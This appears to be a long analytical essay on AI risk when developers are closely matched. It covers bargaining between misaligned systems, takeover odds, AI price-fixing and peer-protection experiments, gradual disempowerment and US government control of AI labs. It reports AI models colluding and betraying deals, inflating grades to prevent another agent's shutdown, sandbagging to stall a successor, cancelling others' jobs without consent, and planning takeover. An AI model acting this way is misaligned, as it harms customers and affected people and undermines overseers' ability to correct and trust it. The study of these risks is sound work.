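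In later versions of the model, systems weigh the odds before attacking. An attack is less attractive because a system may not know whether it is first, and because it must defeat every rival to end up alone. If it has an 80% chance of defeating each rival, and these chances are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 64% with two rivals and 41% with four. Both considerations apply when several developers are nearly level.

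Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that uncertainty about which system is first will favour defence, but this depends on being able to prepare a defence in time. For example, two systems might start three days apart without knowing which was first. If an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence five, either system can protect itself by defending. If an attack takes five days and a defence ten, a system that attacks will beat one that defends, whichever started first, and has an even chance against another attacker. Each then has a strong reason to attack, unless it values peace above victory and trusts the other to do the same.

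If new rivals keep appearing, a misaligned system also has a reason to attack sooner. Suppose its chance of overpowering humanity would grow from 10% to 20% in six months, but the number of equally strong misaligned systems competing for control, including itself, would grow from two to five. If each is equally likely to take control once humanity is overpowered, the system's chance of ending up in control is 5% if it attacks now and 4% if it waits. A lone system could stay hidden until it was almost certain to succeed, but one with rivals might attack even though it would probably fail, and a failed attack would alert people.

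### When would misaligned systems make a deal?

Fighting is wasteful even for systems that care nothing about people. In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen gives an example in which a war between the American Agent-5 and its Chinese rival has a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of Agent-5 winning, and a 10% chance of the rival winning. They could instead hold a lottery to decide which of them is deleted, with a 20% chance of it being Agent-5 and an 80% chance of it being the rival. This would double each system's chance of survival. Any lottery that gives Agent-5 between a 40% and a 90% chance of survival would be better for both than war.

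The two systems can strike such a bargain only if they roughly agree about their relative strength. If Agent-5 thought it had a 70% chance of winning a war and its rival put its own chances at 40%, no lottery could satisfy both. When developers are nearly level and keep their best models secret, each system could easily believe it was ahead.

AI systems that make a deal must also keep it when they could gain by breaking it. In July 2026, the AI testing company Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in a simulation. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

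The incentive is easy to calculate if customers always choose the cheapest machine. While the pact holds, each seller gets a third of the sales and earns about 22 cents for every bottle sold on the street. By cutting its price one cent, Sol would take all the sales and earn 64 cents. The usual way to sustain such a pact is to threaten that one betrayal will end cooperation forever. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, build this threat into their model of price-fixing. Let C be the profit per period from cooperating, D the profit from a betrayal, F the profit per period after cooperation ends, and δ the value a seller gives to profit one period from now, compared with the same profit today. Cooperation is worth keeping if

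δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − F).

If breaking the pact starts a price war that eliminates all profit, the pact holds only if each of the three vending models values profit in the next period at least 66% as much as profit in the present one. With five sellers the threshold is about 80%, because each seller gets a smaller share of the pact's profit.

Patience can sustain a deal only if the betrayed party can retaliate. If one betrayal removes the other party for good, the betrayer keeps its gains in every later period, and the deal isn't worth keeping however patient it is. A pact between two systems that both want to control the future has this problem, because the stronger one would cooperate only until it could win alone.

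Veld considers three ways around this. In the first, neither system can seize power without the other, so both keep needing the deal. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner cooperate on this basis, running many copies of both systems inside one organisation. This works only while each system depends on the other. In the second, each side can check that the other isn't breaking the deal. Until better technology exists, that requires crude measures such as shutting down data centres and cutting the fast connections between chips. These measures are too costly to keep up for long.

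In the third, the parties jointly build a new AI that is stronger than any of them and enforces the agreement. Veld compares this to people who accept a government so that their neighbours can't rob them. Even if one party later grows stronger, the enforcer would stop it from defecting. But each party has to trust the enforcer before switching it on, and a slightly better designer might secretly build in a preference for itself. Humans are in the worst position because they can't check the design at all. In the scenario, many governments accept an enforcer that later betrays them.

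Gatlen doubts that two AI systems could design a system that combines their values. The weaker one couldn't tell whether the stronger was cheating in the design. A system's values may also be spread through its whole network, which would make them hard to extract and combine. Gatlen estimates, based on intuition, a 90% chance that extracting and transplanting Agent-5's values accurately would take more than a year. Negotiations that long would give humans time to become suspicious and other developers time to build something better.

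The first of these objections is weaker when developers are nearly level, since two systems of similar ability can inspect each other's work. But the ability that would let one company's system expose another's would also help the two systems verify a secret deal. Because of this risk, Veld has officials isolate the copies that test each other from the other copies of each system.

### Would an AI trust its own successor?

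A misaligned system that builds its replacement faces the same problem as its developers. If it can't control the new system's goals, it may lose power to a system with different ones. Gatlen thinks *AI 2027* passes over this too quickly, because Agent-4 takes only about a month to produce an Agent-5 that serves it. Gatlen gives a 7% chance that Agent-4 could solve alignment well enough in a month, and a 21% chance that it would believe it had. Otherwise it might secretly underperform, and Gatlen puts the chance of a delay of three months or more at 58%. These estimates are also intuitions.

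Such reluctance would slow an intelligence explosion without any human deciding to slow it. Gatlen expects it to last only until outside pressure, such as a more capable model from a rival, forces the system to go ahead. When the nearest rival is a month behind, that pressure comes quickly. A system that stalls for three months would probably be overtaken by another company's system, an outcome it might like even less than an imperfect successor. If the leading systems at every company hesitated for the same reason, the whole field would slow, but each system would then gain by being the first to stop hesitating, much as in the race between their developers.

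AI systems that distrust their successors are also less likely to build an enforcer together. A system that can't reliably pass its goals to a model it designs alone has even less reason to trust one that a rival helped design.

### Do models from different developers collude?

Andon Labs' vending contests are among the few experiments that put models from competing companies against each other. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the basic test gives each model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending business, and scores it only on its final bank balance. One run can involve up to 6,000 messages. In the competitive version, the models share a location and can email, trade and send each other money. In the July round, they knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which model ran which machine, because the models had human pseudonyms.

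GPT-5.6 Sol came first in that round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices once they learned they would compete on the same busy street. Days before the results came out, Anthropic had said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A model could have a low rate in other tests and still collude to some extent in this one, where making and breaking deals raises its score.

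Models that score similarly on benchmarks don't all behave alike in simulated business contests. In a February round, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with competing models, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a June contest between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both came from Anthropic, so the difference between them is some evidence that the behavior of models from the same developer isn't fully correlated.

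The contests were run only a few times, and a model can learn from ordinary business writing that price-fixing is profitable. But they show that models from different companies can reach an agreement nobody asked for, and that one of them may break it as soon as doing so is profitable.

Keppo and colleagues tested more systematically which differences between agents make collusion harder. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices over many rounds without being able to communicate. Each saw its own sales and profit but not the rules that determined demand. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in its instructions.

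| Competing sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

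Adding sellers eventually broke up the collusion, but three agents raised prices further than two. A gap in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. This counts against the idea that collusion requires equally capable agents. But prices are easy to observe, so a follower can check whether the leader is keeping to the pattern without understanding its reasoning. Agents with less information about their competitors' past prices colluded less, as the theory predicts.

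*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends using models from different providers, arguing that copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without communicating. It cites experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but these paired language models with a different kind of algorithm, not with language models from another company. Models from rival developers may have enough in common to understand each other's signals, and the vending models could simply communicate by email.

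*Colosseum* (2026) tested whether ordinary agents would collude if they had the opportunity. The researchers gave two agents in a cooperative group a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and compared the result with a group that had only a public channel. The pair gained at least some advantage with 58% of the models tested, and with 79% when the researchers prompted the agents to collude. The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half of the models would show a small gain by chance even if the private channel had no effect.

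### Do models protect or report each other?

An AI system might also protect another without having made a deal with it. Potter and colleagues gave models tasks in which following instructions would lead to another AI agent being shut down, such as grading an agent that had performed badly. Some models inflated the grade or took other steps to keep the agent running. *Peer preservation in LLMs* independently repeated part of the study in 2026 with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Each model had a record of how well it had worked with the other agent, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

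The replication confirmed that models protect their peers and generally do so more when the past relationship is good. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical, which at least lets people know about the disagreement.

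In the replication, researchers tested four models with the AI agent replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI. They seem to favour colleagues in general rather than AI systems in particular, so a system that has never worked with a rival company's model might have little tendency to protect it. The replication didn't test this, because none of its variations changed which company had built the other agent.

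There is even less evidence about whether one developer's system would report another's. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) found perhaps only one article that directly examined AI systems as whistleblowers. That article introduced the WhistleBench dataset, which measures how often a model contacts a compliance team, an authority or a journalist about wrongdoing without being told to. A model that reports fraud at a company might also report a dangerous AI, but that report could be harder for people to check. Evidence of fraud can be a few readable emails, while evidence of misalignment may consist of patterns that only another advanced system can interpret. The people who receive the report would then have to decide how far to trust the system that sent it.

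## Could competition push humans out of control without any single takeover?

Humans could also lose control without any AI system, or group of systems, seizing power. If companies and governments that let AI make their decisions do better than those that keep people in charge, the cautious ones will shrink, fail or copy their rivals. Researchers call this slower process *gradual disempowerment*. The competitive pressure behind it resembles the pressure on developers to cut safety spending, but it affects everyone who uses AI.

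### How a company hands over its decisions

Suppose several furniture makers each have yearly sales of $100 million and costs of $95 million. One of them lets AI choose its suppliers and negotiate with them, which saves $3 million and raises its profit from $5 million to $8 million. Its rivals do the same, and competition then lowers prices until customers receive all the savings. The companies that switched are back to $5 million in profit. A company that still uses human buyers has to match the lower prices without the savings, so it earns only $2 million.

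The companies then hand over hiring, and finally strategic decisions such as which products to make and which factories to close. Suppose each of these steps also saves $3 million a year.

| What rivals have handed to AI | Profit of a company that has done the same | Profit of a company that has handed over nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Purchasing | $5 million | $2 million |
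| Purchasing and hiring | $5 million | −$1 million |
| Purchasing, hiring and strategy | $5 million | −$4 million |

A manager who considers only profit will find every step worth taking. By the end, the companies earn no more than they did at the start, customers get cheaper furniture, and no human decides what the factories make. Going back also gets harder. A company that returned to human buyers after the first step would lose $3 million a year and survive, but taking back every decision after the third would cost it $9 million a year, more than its whole profit.

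The figures are invented and based on the assumption that AI does each job better or more cheaply than people. If AI were no better at strategy, the process would stop at hiring.

Lost skills make a return even harder. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will stop training people for work that AI will probably take over, even before AI can do it. There is some evidence that people quickly come to rely on AI. In trials with 1,222 people, those who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help performed worse and gave up more often than those who had never used it (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). The tasks were short exercises such as arithmetic, so the trials can't show what happens to a professional's skills over several years.

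The handover probably happens faster when AI developers are nearly level. A developer with the only good purchasing system could charge almost $3 million a year for it, which would leave furniture makers little reason to switch. It could also insist that a person approve every large contract. If three developers offer equally good systems, the price falls, and any developer that insists on human approval may lose customers to one that doesn't.

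### How could the change become permanent?

In an economy full of such companies, owners could still replace their AI systems and governments could still pass laws. Three accounts explain how people might lose those options.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that trial and error makes AI very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of reported crimes. It helps less with what people actually want, such as useful products and real safety. In his scenario, people at first notice the difference and correct the measures. As society becomes more complex, they need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. A police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People do get richer for a while, so experts can reasonably disagree about whether anything is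 wrong. States that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second part of Christiano's account, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training can favour them because performing well is a good way to gain influence, and tests for good behaviour may only teach them to look well behaved. They remain useful until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes many automated systems fail together. People can't recover if they no longer know how to run essential services without those systems. Christiano added in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

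This account requires widespread use of AI, but not several suppliers. Competition between suppliers would help AI spread, but it would protect against a general breakdown only if their systems failed for different reasons.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which several technology companies turn the same published algorithm into software that can manage a business. Companies that don't use the software fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that can supply its own materials, buildings, electricity and robots. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need for audits. Courts struggle to find any harm because the web sells people cheap goods. By the time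 everyone agrees that the web isn't serving human interests, its facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The web eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

In one of Critch's variations, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Governments could shut down the web only by fighting a civil war. Critch calls the pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out each step. Shutting down one supplier's AI would achieve little if companies could buy a similar system from another.

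The outcome is irreversible only if the production web can run without human workers, defend itself, and control things that people can't live without. Its companies must also stop serving their owners. A fully automated company with an aligned AI could trade just as efficiently and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished, and those shareholders would want to protect the drinking water they need. In the story, the companies' AI systems were trained for productive business, and nobody knows exactly what goals they acquired.

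Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even without misaligned AI. In their account, economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, who can all refuse to cooperate. If AI fills these roles, elections and markets may continue, but people would lose much of the power that made companies and governments listen to them. States that live off oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, who tend to take less part in politics.

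Using one institution to correct another can make matters worse. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their wages, those people depend on the government more than it depends on them. For the loss of human control to be permanent, AI would have to replace people in nearly every role, including the police and the army. Countries that refused to do the same would also have to become too weak to offer an alternative. The competition in this account is mainly between the companies and states that use AI, so it would continue even if they all had the same AI supplier.

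The accounts therefore differ on how much improving alignment would help. It would remove most of the danger that Christiano describes. Critch thinks society would probably have to reduce competitive pressure as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. All three are arguments, not forecasts based on data. The early steps they describe resemble ordinary business decisions, but the claim that nobody could reverse them depends on robots, automated armies and self-sufficient industries that don't yet exist.

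### What happens when AI agents share a task or a resource?

Two studies from October and November 2026 tested whether AI agents that each behave acceptably can still produce a bad result together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied people who share a limited resource. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with a group in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings:

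| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | A separate agent for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Time for testing and merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Appointments at a fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

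In the fourth setting, which involved group meals and trips, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The agents often failed to act or set priorities. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Messaging didn't always help, and at the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could only read and write shared patient notes.

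Paliskara and colleagues were able to recover much of the lost performance. When they added a leader with no jobs of its own, groups of every size that shared the computing budget did better. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic to 95%, higher than the single agent's. Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse, but they need good rules or a leader to set priorities.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked at agents that share a goal. It compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had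 sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with two older or smaller models. But in a second task, involving a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. In ten consulting tasks, the gap was clear with Opus 4.1 and smaller with most other models. A model's general ability therefore didn't predict how safely a team of its copies would behave.

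Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member does its own part and leaves the overall result to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients, or try to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated difference between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. Reviews and group chats didn't reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety and giving everyone a written safety specification usually brought teams close to the single agent's results. The study used only Anthropic's models.

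Neither study simulates an economy. The agents couldn't go bankrupt, win customers or build a reputation over many years, and no group run by humans competed with an automated one, so the results can't show that companies with people in charge will lose. They support a smaller part of the argument, that acceptable behaviour by each agent doesn't guarantee an acceptable result for the group. Prices, contracts and courts might help real companies coordinate better than these agents did. However, several of the remedies relied on someone with authority over the whole group. A company can put one agent in charge of safety across its team, but competing companies have no common manager, so a regulator would have to do that job.

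### Could customers, the public or the law stop it?

Switching to an equally capable supplier works well against faults that customers can see and that cost them money, but less well when AI subtly changes what they believe or want. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that AI was undermining people's judgement, and found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. Switching also changes only which AI makes the decisions. In the furniture example, customers benefit from every step, so they have no reason to object until they care about who is in control.

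Early public use might also expose faults while people can still correct them. Veld thinks a close race could make society more alert because it encourages developers to release models sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. People react to what they expect, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. Opposition to AI could therefore become strong well before AI has replaced most workers, which is a good reason to doubt any account in which society drifts towards disaster without serious conflict.

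Early release is better at revealing sudden, visible failures than at revealing a slow loss of influence. Christiano expects demands for reform but thinks they will often be badly directed. If people fix small failures efficiently, they may never get a medium-sized warning that justifies an expensive response. Some failures stay hidden even after they affect the public. Paliskara and colleagues cite a news report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and that the incident remained secret for weeks. Early release also gives companies a system they can delegate work to. Early release helps most if the public responds after the first step in the furniture example, when there are still human buyers and going back costs $3 million a year. By the third step, going back costs three times as much and few people remember how to do the work.

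A law requiring humans to make certain decisions would address the competitive problem directly. If no furniture maker could hand strategy to AI, none would lose money by leaving it to humans, although customers would pay more. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI's autonomy, but regard such rules mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. That pressure is strongest for goods that companies can make anywhere. A country can more easily keep humans in charge of its own courts, schools and hospitals, because foreign competitors can't simply replace them.

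Even if everyone obeys a law requiring humans to make certain decisions, they may only be approving what an AI recommends. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to work with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of several analytical decisions, the researchers secretly flipped a coin to choose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of these decisions, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but an inspector checking that a human had made each decision would have found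 nothing wrong.

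## Would a government nationalise the leader, its rivals, or all of them?

A government that fears losing control of AI, or losing a race with another country, could take charge of the developers. In full *nationalisation*, the state takes ownership of the companies. In *soft nationalisation*, the companies stay private, but officials have a growing say in what they build, when they release it and whom they sell it to.

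The mildest measures, such as laws requiring developers to report large training runs or submit models for testing, only give the state information. Contracts go further, because a company that depends on government business has a reason to do what the government wants. Officials can work inside a company, as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants. An equity stake gives the state a share of the profits and perhaps some votes. The state can also order a company to serve the military before its other customers. The strongest measures are merging several developers into one project, called *consolidation*, and taking ownership of them.

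Government control of a company can be hard to distinguish from ownership. In 2008 the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their shares.

### What does US law allow?

The Defense Production Act's main power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Other parts let the government pay for new production capacity and collect information from industry. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

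Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches into AI. The military can use an order under the Act to get priority for a model that a company already sells. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse an order if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. A developer could argue that its limits on military use are terms of sale, and that a version of its model without those limits is a new product. The blogger jhallard adds in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the government can't specify the result of a training run the way it can specify a face mask. Forcing a company to change how its model behaves might also violate the Constitution.

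The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Seizing a company without authority from Congress would conflict with a 1952 Supreme Court ruling. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so.

Congress could pass a law authorising a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which normally means the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the government might have to pay for a developer's methods as well as its data centres.

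jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a leading AI company for several years, thinks legal limits matter less than they seem to, because a sufficiently motivated government can change the law. That is plausible in a war. In peacetime it takes votes in Congress, where the companies can lobby.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the US government tightens its control in steps, nearly always through the leading company, OpenBrain. In February 2027 a staffer drafts a memo for the President with options up to full nationalisation. Advisers from the tech industry object that nationalisation would kill "the goose that lays the golden eggs", so the President only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. After Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, military and intelligence staff join its security team. By October, officials help manage the company through a joint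 committee. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. American companies hold about 70% of the world's computing power, so raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20% to 50% takes about 60% of what the other American companies had. The remaining 20% is scattered among small clusters, tied up in critical uses, or too hard to secure.

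This works only because the rivals agree to it. According to a note in *AI 2027*, their leaders accept token payments for their computing power and don't sue. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new structure, overseen by five to ten executives and a similar number of officials. The leaders have little to lose, since they were already falling behind, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does.

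The rivals would have much less reason to agree if the companies were level. An executive whose model is as good as OpenBrain's would be trading a real chance of winning for a seat on a committee, and would be unlikely to accept a token payment. Without the rivals' consent, the President would have to ask Congress for new powers or defend a doubtful use of the Act in court. A court case could easily last longer than the two months this part of the story covers.

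The gain in speed might also be modest. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan's model assumes, going from 20% to 50% of the world's supply makes research about 58% faster. That gain would disappear if the disruption from merging made the combined organisation 37% less productive. This risk is small in the story because AI systems do nearly all the research by then, but it would be large if the merger happened a year or two earlier.

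### One big project or gradual control?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expected a single project. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a programme like the Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. He argued that private companies can't protect such a technology from Chinese spies and shouldn't decide alone how to use it. He allowed that the companies might formally stay private and work for the government much as defence contractors do.

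The AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke think this covers only a small part of the possibilities. They describe thirteen sets of measures, from reporting rules to board seats and control over who may buy a model, and expect the government to adopt more of them as its security worries grow. Total nationalisation would be a last resort. Some of the leading developers belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of the business. A government takeover would also end the competition that many officials credit for America's lead.

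Gradual control could still end in one project, as it does in *AI 2027*, so the two forecasts differ mainly over what officials would do once they believed superintelligence was close. Cheng and Katzke's version is more likely if the leading developers are nearly level, because a rule about testing or security can apply to all of them at once, whereas a single project would require the government to decide which company the others must join.

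### What changes when there is no obvious champion?

Suppose the best model is worth $100 million a year to the military and the second best, at the same price, is worth $98 million. If the maker of the best model insists on unwelcome conditions, the military can switch and lose only $2 million a year. If the second-best model were worth $60 million, switching would cost $40 million a year, and officials would have much more reason to force the company to cooperate or to take it over. When models are nearly equal, each company therefore has less bargaining power against the state, but the state also gains less from owning any one of them.

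A government's threat to switch suppliers works only if another supplier accepts its terms. If every leading developer refused to help with autonomous weapons, the government would gain nothing by switching, however similar the models were.

A government that still wanted a champion would have trouble choosing one. The model with the best overall score may be weak at software engineering, and first place can change within weeks. jhallard suggests that officials would judge companies by what they can observe, such as benchmark positions, compliance records and eagerness to agree to terms. In one of jhallard's scenarios, the government picks a willing company that is somewhat behind. It would give up almost no capability if that company were two weeks behind the leader, but a lot if the gap were six months. Closely matched developers that understand this have a reason to drop their conditions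 before anyone asks them to.

The companies can also resist together. Gatlen argues that Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have enough political influence to stop the government from favouring a rival or forcing them into a merger. Their resistance is a stronger obstacle when the companies are level, because each has more to lose. But one of them could also use its influence to become the champion, and a company that expects a merger anyway may lobby to lead it rather than prevent it.

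Staff may be the hardest part to nationalise. Researchers have never written down much of the knowledge that keeps a developer at the frontier. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are rich enough to quit on principle. Even when researchers do move, their new employer doesn't reliably gain their old employer's abilities. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard observes that Meta still hadn't regained a place among the top American developers.

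jhallard traces what might happen if the government forced a single company to remove its model's safety limits. Employees work less hard, and a few senior safety researchers resign. Investors worry that the state will take the company's technology, so it struggles to raise the money it has already promised to spend on chips. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which slow it further. Customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

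This is a thought experiment, and each step could fail. A company might replace the people who leave, or the government might pay it well enough to keep investors happy. The chain of events also depends on the developers being nearly level, so that staff and customers can find a comparable employer or product within days. They would give up much more by leaving a company that was a year ahead. A government could stop them from moving to a domestic rival by taking over all the leading American developers at once, although some people would then move abroad or leave the field.

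jhallard expects the staff's bargaining power to shrink as companies automate their research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can collapse under pressure, but one run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would be much easier to control. A government might therefore get what it wants by waiting, though officials may feel they can't wait if developers are only weeks apart and progress is speeding up.

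### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The first serious test came in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

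In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms. When the company still refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. The designation bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

These two threats imply opposite views of the company. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude makes sense if the military can't do without it, but in that case banning Claude doesn't. A federal judge in California later made a similar point, noting that invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, not as a danger to it.

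The Pentagon had other suppliers. Chatham House notes that OpenAI and Meta had also signed deals with it by 2025, and The Cairo Review describes OpenAI's government work as expanding. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued against the ban by saying that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If another model is just as good, the government can protect itself by switching, without punishing the supplier it leaves.

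The courts have split, partly because the government used two different laws. The Pentagon made one designation under a defence procurement law and another under a general federal purchasing law, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The Californian court suspended the first on March 26, about a month after the dispute became public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second while it considered the case (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

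In August the Californian judge ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process before acting. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority's reason was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it wouldn't perform authorised security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

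The September ruling could matter to other developers. Every developer keeps retraining its models and could in principle change how they treat military requests. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a security risk, officials could threaten any company that sets conditions, without using the Defense Production Act or buying shares.

On balance, the dispute supports the idea that when developers are nearly level, switching to a rival is more attractive to a government than seizing a company. The government threatened to compel Anthropic but chose to exclude it. Officials still didn't treat the leading models as interchangeable. The Californian judge noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its strongest model for hacking. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.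 Companies can be level on general benchmarks while one of them leads in the skill the state wants most.

### Who decides when a model is released?

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing requirement. The Cairo Review describes this as access without formal control, but also reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access.

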